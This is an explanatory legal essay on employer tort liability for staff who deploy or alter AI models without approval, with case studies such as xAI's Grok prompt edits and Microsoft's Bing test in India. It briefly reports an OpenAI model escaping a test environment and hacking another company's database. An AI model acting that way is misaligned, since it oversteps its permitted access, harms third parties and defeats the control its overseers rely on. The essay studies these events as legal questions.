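# Liability of AI developers for unsanctioned deployments by their own staff

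## What is an unsanctioned deployment, and how can the company be made to pay for it?

An unsanctioned deployment happens when an AI developer's employee puts a model, or a change to a model, into use without the approval that the company's rules require. The employee might release a new model early, edit the instructions of a public chatbot, or post a secret model's files online. The employee can rarely afford to compensate outsiders who are harmed as a result. Whether the employer must pay instead is mainly a question of tort law, which lets the victim of a wrong sue for damages. Statutes written for AI play a smaller part. As of October 2026, there was no known court decision on such a deployment at an AI developer, so lawyers have to reason from settled rules and hypothetical facts.

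### From training to release

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article by Ramakrishnan, describes how a developer prepares a model for public use. The developer first trains the model on a vast body of text until it predicts the next word well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, reason through hard problems and refuse dangerous requests. Engineers then add other software, including a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that a chatbot's users normally do not see.

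The developer's own staff are usually the first to use the finished model. They use it to write code, speed up AI research and monitor other models, and this internal deployment may begin long before any release. The developer may then give limited access to chosen outsiders. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave a model with strong hacking abilities to custodians of critical infrastructure and a few others before releasing it more widely.

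Public release takes two main forms, which differ in how much control the developer keeps if someone releases a model by mistake or in defiance of orders. In a closed release, the model stays on servers that the developer controls, and customers reach it through a website or a programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, cut off a user or withdraw the model. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then copy them and, with modest skill, remove the safeguards with further training, and no one can recall the copies.

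Deployment continues after launch, because the developer keeps changing the live system. Adding a line to a system prompt is also a deployment. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed an unauthorized system prompt edit for its chatbot's behavior in May 2025.

A release procedure is the set of tests, reviews and sign-offs that a company requires before a deployment, and it can apply at any of these stages. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability that trigger one. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to such harm and also needs safeguards during development, before anyone outside the company has access. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and may recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection.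 Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can accept or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. In April 2026, Anthropic added an outside check by authorizing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from management, to request external review of the company's risk reports. Published frameworks like these deal with the gravest dangers. Smaller changes go through ordinary engineering approvals that outsiders seldom see, if a company has rules for them at all.

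### What the term leaves out

Most lawsuits against AI developers so far concern releases that the company approved. In 2025, the family of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, which answered that the model had passed thorough testing before release. The dispute is about whether OpenAI took enough care, and the family can win even if nobody broke an internal rule.

A deployment is still sanctioned when top management overrides safety advice to make it. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can reject its safety group's recommendation, so a chief executive who launches a model against that recommendation is following the company's procedure. The launch is the company's own act, and a court need not ask whether an employee acted outside the scope of her job. But an executive who launches a model after hiding a failed test from the people who must approve it has made an unsanctioned deployment,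 just as a junior engineer would have.

Unsanctioned deployments are hardest to identify when they involve AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into another company's database. OpenAI responded by tightening the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). If no employee directed the attack, it was not an unsanctioned deployment. But if an engineer had started the test without a required approval, her internal use of the model would have been one. Some scholars would treat the model as a kind of employee and hold the developer responsible for its "torts". Ramakrishnan rejects this idea because he thinks what matters is whether the developer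 behaved reasonably. California has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously.

### One deployment, three motives

Suppose a developer has built a model that is good at finding weaknesses in industrial software and has not yet approved it for release. One of the developer's engineers makes it available anyway. Criminals use it to break into the control systems of several factories and wreck machinery worth $200 million.

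- In variant A she opens public access two weeks early so that her team meets a launch target.
- In variant B she thinks the model is ready, but carelessly skips a test that the procedure requires.
- In variant C she has fallen out with her managers and publishes the weights out of a grudge.

After the early launch or the skipped test, the company can still switch off the model, which remains on its servers, but it cannot recall the published weights.

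The damage to machinery matters legally because American negligence law protects people against physical injury and damage to their property, but allows recovery for purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. If the criminals had emptied bank accounts instead, the victims might have lost the same amount but had a much weaker claim.

### Routes to payment

The engineer is personally liable if she wronged the factory owners, but she is judgment-proof, meaning she has too few assets to pay for a loss of this size. The same can be true of a company. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that a firm whose possible liabilities exceed its assets can lose only those assets, so it has less reason to be careful. A large AI developer can pay $200 million, so the owners will sue it. American law offers them two fairly clear routes and a doubtful third, and public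 authorities have a separate route.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong even if the employer was not at fault. The owners must prove that the engineer was an employee, that she committed a tort against them, and that she did so within the scope of her employment. If they succeed, the company is liable even if its release procedure was exemplary. The tort in the first two variants would be negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom she owed it. Her breach of a company rule is evidence of negligence but does not prove it, because a company's rules may be stricter than the law. Ramakrishnan cites the test for scope in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an unofficial summary of American law that courts often follow. Under that test, an act is outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of conduct and the employee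 does not intend it to serve any purpose of the employer. An engineer trying to meet a launch target intends to serve her employer, unlike one acting on a grudge, but courts use more than one test for scope, and not all of them treat motive as decisive.

Direct liability rests on the company's own carelessness. The owners must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this failure caused their loss. They might point to a release system that let one person publish a model alone, or to managers who had ignored earlier evasions. They need not show that the engineer acted within the scope of employment, so this route is more promising when the engineer acted from spite. Ramakrishnan discusses a similar case, in which a developer guards a model poorly and an insider steals it and uses it to kill. He thinks the developer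 owes a duty of care in that case, because courts often impose one on the holder of a dangerous thing when theft is foreseeable and the harm severe. The Florida Supreme Court did so in 2008 for a holder of anthrax. He accepts that it is unclear how far developers are liable in general for criminals' misuse of their models.

Causation may be hard for the owners to prove on both routes, because they must show that the company's carelessness made the difference, not just that the model helped the criminals. If the skipped test would have missed the model's hacking ability, skipping it changed nothing. In the early launch, the company can argue that its reviewers would have passed the same model two weeks later and that the criminals would have used it then. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability for AI (liability that does not depend on a lack of care), argues that this requirement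 will make it difficult to hold developers liable. Ramakrishnan replies that courts relax the proof when the negligence is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court found it enough that an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that such an accident then happened. That reasoning fits a skipped safety test fairly well, since the test is meant to catch dangerous abilities. It helps the owners less with the early launch, unless the missing two weeks of review would have changed the model or stopped its release. With published weights, the developer has no logs of use, so the owners may also be unable to show which model the criminals ran.

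Product liability applies to a business that sells or otherwise distributes a defective product. The claimant must prove the sale or distribution, the defect, and that the defect caused harm, but under some versions of the doctrine she need not prove carelessness. Under California's standard jury instruction on defective design, once she shows that the design was a substantial factor in her harm, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. It is still an open question whether a model counts as a product. A federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), but no state court has clearly settled the question for software.

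Even if models count as products, product liability may not help the factory owners much. When the engineer posts the weights out of a grudge, the company has arguably not sold or distributed anything, and on Ramakrishnan's reasoning the case falls under negligence. In the early launch and the skipped test, the company does supply the model to customers through its own service. But the owners are mainly complaining about a missing check, and a model that works as its makers intended may not be defective.

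A public authority can seek statutory penalties without an injured claimant, but it must prove that the company broke a statutory duty, and the penalties do not compensate victims. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most capable models to adopt safety frameworks and report certain incidents. California's act also penalizes a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, so an engineer who bypasses the release procedure may put her employer in breach before anyone is hurt. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Such a document gives the authorities specific commitments to which they can hold the company. Some statutes let victims sue, including a 2025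 California act on companion chatbots, but that act covers only certain injuries from those chatbots and would not help the owner of a wrecked factory.

### What the prospect of paying may change

Economists generally expect liability to make companies more careful. Trout explains that, under ideal conditions, a firm that bears the losses it causes will add precautions until the next one would cost as much as it is worth to society. A developer that could owe $200 million for one engineer's shortcut therefore has reason to enforce its release rules more strictly. It can require two people for every release, record who changed what, and discipline staff who evade a test even when no harm follows.

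The same prospect may lead people to report fewer breaches. Ramakrishnan observes that a company that investigates the risks of its products also creates evidence for people who sue it. That evidence may help them prove causation. It may also show that the company knew of the danger, which can expose the company to punitive damages (money awarded beyond the loss to punish and deter). He is writing about companies' testing and disclosure, but the reasoning extends to what employees tell their managers. In a 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, Anthropic promised staff a way to notify a designated officer anonymously of possible noncompliance. Such a message gives the company a chance to act, but if it does nothing, the message may help a claimant show that the company knew.

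A colleague might notice on the first morning that the engineer skipped the test. The model is still on the company's servers, and if she sent a short message to the right person, the company could take it offline before the criminals find it. But if managers punish staff who report such problems, or lawyers have warned everyone to be careful what they put in writing, she may say nothing and the model will stay up.

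## When have staff at AI companies gone around the rules?

Only a few cases are public, and the two clearest are both from xAI. Most caused little harm of the kind that tort law compensates, and no outsider is publicly reported to have received damages. Almost all the evidence comes from the companies and former insiders, so it is often unclear whether an employee broke any rule.

### xAI's two prompt changes

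In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok who turned on a setting that displayed its reasoning found a new instruction from its system prompt, which xAI let users read. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reproduced it: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, replied on X that an employee had "pushed the change without asking." He said the employee had thought it would help, and had come from OpenAI and not yet absorbed xAI's culture. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), Babuschkin also said that Musk had played no part and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

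Babuschkin did not say which rule the employee had broken. He wished the employee had "asked for confirmation before pushing the change," but he could have said that whether or not xAI required confirmation. If xAI did not require it, the edit was unwise but was not an unsanctioned deployment. If it did, the case resembles the careless shortcut in variant B. The harm was slight. Grok briefly gave slanted answers about two public figures, and it is hard to think of anyone who could have sued over that.

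The second change embarrassed xAI far more. On May 14, 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that one user had asked about a picture of a dog. Another had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. When users complained, Grok would apologize and then return to the subject. CNBC got the same behavior when it questioned Grok itself.

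xAI responded the next day with a statement on X, which VentureBeat printed in full. At about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change violated internal policies, and whoever made it had "circumvented" the company's code review, the step at which someone else checks a change before it goes live. The company announced three remedies:

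- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review.
- It would have a team watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

Outsiders could see Grok's strange answers and, later, the published prompts. But they had only xAI's word that the change was unauthorized, that someone had evaded an existing review process, and that the company had conducted a "thorough investigation." xAI did not name the person responsible or explain how the change got through. CNN asked whether the company had suspended or dismissed the employee, but had received no reply when it published its report. CNN also attributed the phrase "rogue employee" to xAI, but the phrase came from Grok's reply to a user, not from the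 company's statement. A chatbot can't know who edited its prompt unless someone tells it, so Grok's reply is not evidence of who made the change.

The motive is also unclear. VentureBeat listed a political stunt, a disgruntled employee and a failed experiment as possibilities. These would fit different variants and perhaps lead to different legal results. If someone did circumvent the review, forgetfulness is a less likely explanation, which counts against variant B. That leaves an employee who thought the change would please the company, as in variant A, or one who wanted to embarrass it, as in variant C. xAI has published nothing that helps to choose between them.

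Publishing the prompts on GitHub let the public follow each change, but a prompt is only one influence on a chatbot's answers. The Decoder described tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The company might have retrained the model or adjusted its output in some other way. When someone asked for openness about those methods too, Babuschkin replied "Good point." The Decoder also reported that on May 15 Grok had cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and that xAI had not said whether the previous day's edit was the cause.

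In July 2025 Grok behaved even worse, praising Hitler and producing antisemitic stereotypes after an update that xAI did not initially describe as unauthorized. Musk had announced a significant improvement to Grok a few days before. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* traced the behavior to a new line in the system prompt, which told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. The behavior continued until xAI removed the line. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report the company to the European Commission. If the new line went through the review that xAI had promised in May, the reviewers approved it. Even when a release procedure ensures that the right people approve a change, they may approve a bad one.

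### Microsoft's test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a chatbot in its Bing search engine on users in India. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, and the two companies had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft says the companies established the board's processes in 2021 and that models above agreed capability levels had to go through it before their first release. The dispute is about whether the test used such a model and, if so, whether the board had approved it.

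Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, discussed Microsoft's test of Bing in India in a 2024 New York Times interview, republished by the NZ Herald. Some OpenAI employees believed that the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

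Microsoft has changed its account of which model it tested in India. In a statement quoted in Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It*, the company confirmed that it had tested a chat feature there and said the feature was based on "earlier models". In 2024 its spokesman Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. In April 2026 an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker again said that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without clearance. Microsoft then confirmed that the model was GPT-4, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

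That confirmation rests on one news report and concerns only which model Microsoft used, not whether the board had approved the test. The claim that it had not comes from Kokotajlo, The New Yorker and a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. All three drew on people inside OpenAI, quite possibly the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent accounts would be. Still, the claim is specific and has survived two further investigations. It is more likely than not that the test went ahead without the approval it needed.

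The known harm was modest. The chatbot became notorious in February 2023, when it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have run into trouble with it months earlier. Semafor criticized Microsoft for not revealing at first that it had tested the chatbot there or what it might have learned. No user is on record as claiming damages. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, includes the test among the reasons OpenAI's board came to distrust its chief executive, who had not told the directors about it. He had also told them that the joint committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but a director later learned that it had approved only one.

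The motive looks most like variant A, since Microsoft was preparing a product and apparently did not wait for the reviewers. But no account identifies an individual who acted against Microsoft's wishes. If managers with the authority to run the test chose to do so, it was Microsoft's own act, even if it broke the company's agreement with OpenAI. Unlike the employer in the factory example, OpenAI did not employ the staff involved, so a user harmed by the test could not easily have held it vicariously liable for what they did. She would have had to show that OpenAI itself was careless, perhaps by supplying the model without first making sure that the board had given its approval.

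### A self-driving car and a sabotaged training run

Only one of these cases involved a serious physical injury. In 2011 Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, altered the cars' software so that he could take them on routes it otherwise blocked, according to a 2018 article in The New Yorker. Isaac Taylor, an executive on the project, objected, and Levandowski took him out in one of the cars to change his mind. On a freeway, their Prius boxed in a Camry that was trying to merge. The Camry spun into the median. Levandowski swerved to avoid it, and Taylor hurt his spine so badly that he later needed several operations.

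According to the article, which relied partly on unnamed sources, the two men did not go back to check on the other driver, and no one told the police that a self-driving car had been involved. Levandowski later defended the drive as a source of valuable data and stayed at Google until 2016.

This is a clearer case of variant A than anything at xAI. Levandowski knew about the restriction and removed it on purpose, apparently because he thought the project was moving too slowly. The Camry's driver had at least a damaged car, a kind of loss that negligence law covers. But he could hardly sue Google if he did not know that its software had been driving the car beside him. Taylor, however, worked for Google. An American employee hurt at work normally has to claim workers' compensation, a no-fault insurance scheme, and cannot sue the employer for negligence.

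A case in China partly matches Variant C. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. It denied rumors that the sabotage had cost it many millions of dollars and said that its commercial products were unaffected. The next month, Chinese media reported that it had sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. This was not an unsanctioned deployment, because the intern was accused of damaging a model in training and did not put anything into use. The loss also fell on ByteDance itself, so any damages would go to the company. The case still gives some idea of how little an employer could recover from an employee after a much larger accident, since a former intern would struggle to pay $1 million, let alone the $200 million that the factory owners lost.

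As of October 2026, no employee of an AI developer was publicly known to have released or changed a model without permission that year. OpenAI's AI agents carried out the year's most prominent incident, the July attack on Hugging Face.

### When management takes the shortcut

A company can also skip its own safety work without anyone disobeying an order. A teenager's family alleges this in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over his suicide filed in a California court in August 2025. According to the complaint, OpenAI moved up the launch of its model GPT-4o to May 13, 2024, a day before a Google event, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. The complaint also alleges that Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI denies that it neglected testing or caused the death. No court had ruled on the allegation by October 2026.

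The alleged motive, to get a product out by a certain date, is the same as the engineer's in variant A. But Altman had authority to set the launch date, so by the family's account the release was sanctioned, and OpenAI cannot blame a disobedient subordinate.

The suit can also uncover more than press reports can, because each side in an American lawsuit can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. If the case goes far enough, the family's lawyers can read the testing schedule and ask who shortened it. Nobody had comparable access to xAI's records of the two prompt changes, because nobody had a compensable injury to sue over.

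### Why "a rogue employee did it" is hard to check

Blaming one person's unauthorized act is attractive to a company in trouble because it suggests that the product, the rules and the managers are sound, and that closer checks on staff would fix the problem. This explanation mattered especially to xAI because both changes seemed to favor Musk's interests or opinions. VentureBeat noted that Musk had himself promoted claims of white genocide in South Africa, and the February instruction protected him from criticism. If an employee acted alone, the match with Musk's interests or opinions was either a coincidence or an attempt to please him.

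Some journalists did not believe xAI's account of the May 2025 change to Grok. Gizmodo guessed that Musk had demanded the change, and compared it with an episode in 2023 when he flew to San Francisco to have Twitter's algorithm altered because a post by President Biden had drawn more views than his own. The 2023 episode is a reason to ask whether Musk was involved, but it is not evidence about what happened in May 2025. The change was crude, and a reviewer would probably have noticed Grok talking about South Africa when people asked about baseball. That fits xAI's account fairly well, but it fits an order from above just as well, because a senior person can also tell an engineer to skip the review.

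If the order came from someone entitled to waive the review, the edit was a sanctioned deployment. To find out, an outsider would need the record of who made the change, the messages that preceded it, and an interview with the employee. xAI held the record and the messages, and it did not name the employee. Anonymity may have spared that person a good deal of harassment, but it also prevented reporters from asking them whether xAI's account was true.

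Former employees can sometimes reveal what a company does not, but they may lose a lot of money by doing so. OpenAI's standard departure papers barred people from criticizing the company, under threat of losing their equity. Kokotajlo refused to sign and was prepared to give up about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI later said that it would drop the clause and had never taken back anyone's vested equity. If he had signed, the public might have heard about the Indian test much later. Ramakrishnan observes that society relies heavily on AI developers to discover and understand the risks of their models. Society also relies on them just as heavily to find out who broke the rules.

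The explanation is less useful in court than in public. An employee who made a change because he "thought it would help" was trying to serve his employer, which tends to bring the act within the scope of employment. A company that says one person got around its review at three in the morning also points future claimants to possible carelessness of its own, particularly if something similar had happened three months before.

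## When does an American employer answer for an employee who broke its rules?

An American employer can be vicariously liable for an act it expressly forbade. Courts developed the rules mainly in cases about vehicles and violence at work, and no court is known to have applied them to the release of an AI model. In the factory example, the company would probably be liable for the early launch and the skipped test. If the engineer published the weights out of a grudge, the company would probably not be vicariously liable in states that follow the Restatement (Third), but a California court could rule either way.

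### The employee must have committed a tort

Vicarious liability passes an employee's liability on to her employer, so claimants must first show that the employee is liable. In *Perez v. Van Groningen & Sons, Inc* (1986), the California Supreme Court treated this question separately from whether the employee had acted within the scope of his employment. A farm worker, Eulalio Garcia, took his young nephew along on a tractor while he tilled his employer's orchard. A low branch knocked the boy into the machinery, and he lost part of a leg and the use of an arm. The court held that Garcia had acted within the scope of his employment. But a jury could still reasonably find that Garcia had been careful enough, so the nephew had to prove negligence at a new trial to hold the farm liable.

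The factory owners also have to prove carelessness. Skipping a required safety test on a model with strong hacking abilities is fairly good evidence of it, and publishing the model's weights is stronger evidence. An early launch is more debatable if the model had already passed most of its tests.

Claims for purely financial loss often fail at this stage, because negligence law usually imposes no duty to protect strangers from such loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses sued for income they lost when a leak at a gas storage site drove thousands of people from their homes for months. The California Supreme Court held that the gas company owed them no duty of care for lost income alone, partly because the court saw no sensible way to decide which of the many affected businesses should recover.

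People whose bank accounts the criminals emptied would face the same difficulty. If the engineer owed them no duty, there was no negligence for her employer to answer for, even if she was plainly acting within the scope of her job. Courts make exceptions for people with a special relationship to the defendant. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant could sue a contractor hired by its landlord after his slow renovation cost it business. A hospital would therefore have a better claim than a stranger if the developer had adapted the model for it. The limit also does not protect someone who commits fraud.

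### Why a company rule is not a defense

The farm's manager testified that he had banned passengers on tractors because of the danger and had told Garcia so two years earlier. Garcia denied it. The California Supreme Court considered the ban irrelevant because Garcia was tilling the orchard as instructed when the accident happened. It quoted a leading treatise: "A master cannot escape liability merely by ordering his servant to act carefully." Otherwise every employer would give the order and victims would rarely recover anything.

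The court gave three reasons for making employers pay even when they are not at fault. Liability encourages them to prevent accidents, makes victims more likely to be compensated, and spreads the loss among those who benefit from the business. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, adds a moral argument. She compares an agent to a technology that lets a person do more than she could alone, and argues that whoever enjoys the benefits should bear the foreseeable costs. On this view, an AI company should bear the risk that one of its engineers will launch a model badly, because its founders could not build and launch a large model by themselves. Dalley accepts that hiring someone is a remote cause of what that person later does, but she thinks it is enough because the employer chose to work through other people.

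Justice Lucas, dissenting in *Perez*, would have treated willful disobedience of a safety order as a departure from the job, at least where obedience would have prevented the accident. That rule would suit AI developers well, because most of a release procedure is safety orders. But it would let a company protect itself by writing strict rules it did not enforce. Under the majority's approach, a safety rule helps the company only if its staff obey it.

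The company could still try to distinguish *Perez* because Garcia had permission to drive the tractor and broke a rule about how to do it, whereas the engineer had no permission to open public access at all. The court's reliance on *Foss v. Anthony Industries* (1983) weakens this argument. In *Foss*, an employer was liable for the negligent driving of an employee whom it had told not to drive its truck.

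### The Restatement tests

Many state courts take their test for scope from one of two editions of the Restatement of Agency. The Second dates from 1958 and the Third from 2006. In *Tiffany Vargas et al. v. Riverbend Management LLC* (2024), the Maine Supreme Judicial Court printed and compared both. Under section 228 of the Second, an act is within the scope of employment only if it meets these conditions:

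- It is the kind of work that the employee was hired to do.
- It occurs substantially within the authorized time and place.
- The employee is acting at least partly to serve the employer.
- If she intentionally uses force against someone, the employer could have expected it.

Section 229 lists ten facts to weigh when the employer did not authorize the act. In variant A, the early launch, several favor the factory owners. The company supplied the tools the engineer used, and it had reason to expect that staff with a launch target might cut corners. She also sought a result the company wanted, though by a method it had ruled out. Other facts favor the company. It had assigned release decisions to other people, and bypassing all of them is a large departure from normal practice. A court must also consider whether the act was seriously criminal, which matters most in variant C because publishing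 an employer's trade secrets can be a crime.

Under section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an employee acts within the scope of employment when she performs assigned work or engages in conduct subject to the employer's control. The exception is an independent course of conduct that she does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Because of the word "any", the exception does not cover an engineer who launches early partly to win a promotion and partly to help her team, since she still intends to serve her employer.

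The official comments also help the factory owners. Work remains within the scope of employment when the employee does it carelessly or merely disregards instructions. The Third Restatement also gives less weight to time and place, since many professionals do not work fixed hours in one place. An engineer who opens public access from her kitchen at 3 a.m. can therefore be acting within the scope of her employment.

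An employee working away from home can still act outside the job. In *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc* (2012), the Arizona Supreme Court adopted section 7.07. An engineer on a long assignment away from home had hit a motorcyclist while driving back to his hotel after dinner with a colleague. His employer was not liable, because it did not control his evenings and the trip did not serve its business. Potts, in *Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering, Inc. and the Role of Control*, concludes that control is now the only test in Arizona and that purpose is merely evidence of control. That goes too far, because the court also relied on the absence of a business purpose. If control were the only test, a developer might be liable even when an employee acted out of a grudge, because the developer controls who can access its weights.

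An employee can leave the scope of employment in a moment. The Restatement (Third) of Agency gives the example of a restaurant manager who loses his temper while handling a complaint and slams his fist into a stack of trays, injuring the customer. The restaurant is liable for that injury, but not for an attack on the customer after the manager follows him into the parking lot. Similarly, an engineer who opens a file of model weights to run an assigned test is doing her job, but she may no longer be doing it if she uploads the file to a public website a minute later.

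A company's record of enforcing its rules can also affect whether it is liable. In the Maine case, a McDonald's worker shouted a racial slur at two customers in the parking lot. The Maine Supreme Judicial Court held that the restaurant's owner was not vicariously liable under the state's civil rights act. The owner had trained its staff under a zero-tolerance policy, had received no earlier complaints about this worker, and fired him within a week. The court reasoned that when an employer vigorously enforces a ban on discrimination, an employee who discriminates is unlikely to be trying to serve the employer. If the employer ignores breaches, the employee may well think he is doing what the employer wants.

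This reasoning would help an AI developer less than it helped the restaurant. Strict enforcement is evidence of what the employee was trying to do, and in variant A the launch target already shows that the engineer was trying to help the company. But lax enforcement could hurt the company. If managers had praised earlier teams that launched without approval, the company would find it hard to claim that this engineer was acting for herself.

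### California's broader rule

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, where an employer can be liable even if the employee did not mean to serve it. The state once required that intent. In *Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995), the California Supreme Court traced the change to *Carr v. Wm. C. Crowell Co.* (1946), in which a building worker threw a hammer at another firm's employee during an argument over the job. He was not trying to help his employer, but the employer was liable because the dispute arose from the work.

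Under the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction *CACI No. 3720. Scope of Employment* (2025), the claimant must prove that the act was reasonably related to the employee's kind of work, or was reasonably foreseeable in light of the business or her job. Under the Council's *CACI No. 3722. Scope of Employment* (2025), an unauthorized act can fall within the scope of employment if it was one of a series of authorized acts or arose from a risk inherent in the business. It can do so even if it broke a company rule and did not benefit the employer. Under the California Civil Jury Instructions' *3723. Substantial Deviation* (2017), an employee who combines personal business with her employer's stays within the scope of employment unless she deviates substantially from her duties.

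In vicarious liability, an employee's conduct is "foreseeable" if it is not so unusual or startling, for that kind of business, that it would be unfair to count the loss as a business cost. This differs from negligence, where a risk is foreseeable if it is likely enough that a sensible person would guard against it. In *Farmers Ins. Group v. County of Santa Clara* (1995), the California Supreme Court applied the distinction to a deputy sheriff who had sexually harassed colleagues at a county jail. His insurer argued that harassment is common at work, but the court held that the risk had to be typical of running a jail and found that harassment was not.

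The same court had gone further in *Mary M. v. City of Los Angeles* (1991), where a police sergeant raped a woman he had stopped for erratic driving. It looked at the whole encounter, which began as ordinary police work, and let a jury's verdict against the city stand. But it based the decision on the unique power that society gives police officers. In *Lisa M.* it refused to hold a hospital vicariously liable for an ultrasound technician who sexually assaulted a patient. The job gave him the opportunity, but his motives did not come from anything that happened at work. In *Maria D. v. Westec Residential Security, Inc* (2000), the California Court of Appeal also refused to hold a security company vicariously liable for an alleged rape by a guard on duty. Someone harmed by published weights might argue that the engineer, like the sergeant, had exceptional power from her employer. Given the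 decisions on the technician and the guard, that argument is unlikely to succeed by itself.

A jury usually decides this question, and the instructions do not make it easy. In *Perez*, the jurors asked the trial judge to explain "scope of employment" again, and he told them they already had an adequate definition. Their foreman reported that they agreed on nearly everything else but were split on whether Garcia was acting within the scope of employment.

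### Applying the tests to the three variants

The table gives likely answers on scope alone. The factory owners must still prove the engineer's tort and that it caused their loss.

| Variant | Restatement (Third) | California | Main uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: early launch | Probably within scope | Probably within scope | How close releasing models was to her job |
| B: skipped test | Almost certainly within scope | Almost certainly within scope | Very little on scope |
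| C: weights published from a grudge | Probably outside scope | Uncertain | Whether a grudge against managers counts as arising from work |

The skipped test is the easiest case, because it is simply assigned work done badly.

Whether the company is liable for the early launch depends partly on the employee's job. If she normally prepares models for release, she did her own work too soon and without permission. If she is an accountant who borrowed a colleague's password, the launch has little to do with the job she was hired for, and her wish to help the company may not be enough to bring it within the scope of her employment. A researcher who built the model but had no role in releasing it falls between these two cases. A court would probably find that she acted within the scope of her employment too, since her team's purpose was to get the model to the public.

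Under the Third Restatement, the engineer probably acted outside the scope of her employment when she published the weights out of a grudge, because she wanted to hurt the company and did not intend to serve any purpose of its business. According to one of the official comments, an employer cannot effectively control intentional misconduct unconnected with assigned work. An employer has more control over model weights than over a fistfight, because a developer can stop any one person from copying them. But a court would more likely use that fact to ask whether the company itself had been careless than to expand the scope of her employment.

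The answer could change if she published the weights because she sincerely believed that openness was part of the company's mission and that its managers had betrayed it. The factory owners could then argue that she meant to serve one of her employer's purposes. Besides sincerity, the Maine Supreme Judicial Court considers whether the conduct was so extreme, and so remote from the employer's interests, that nobody could reasonably have meant it to serve them. Publishing a closely guarded model would probably meet that description.

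In California, the factory owners' best argument is that the grudge came from work. The engineer fell out with her managers, perhaps over a promotion or a canceled project, and retaliated with something she could reach only through her job. The worker with the hammer was also angry about work, and the court held his employer liable. In *Lisa M.*, the court contrasted cases like his with that of the technician, whose feelings had nothing to do with his duties.

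The company can answer that the worker threw the hammer at a man during a quarrel with him, while the engineer planned her act, aimed it at her own employer, and harmed strangers to the dispute. *Farmers* also lists limits that favor the company. Vicarious liability does not cover an employee who substantially deviates from her duties for personal purposes, and the court cited a fire marshal who set fire to business premises while inspecting them. The city was not liable for the arson, even though his job had given him access to the building. But he had acted from a personal compulsion, not from anger about his work.

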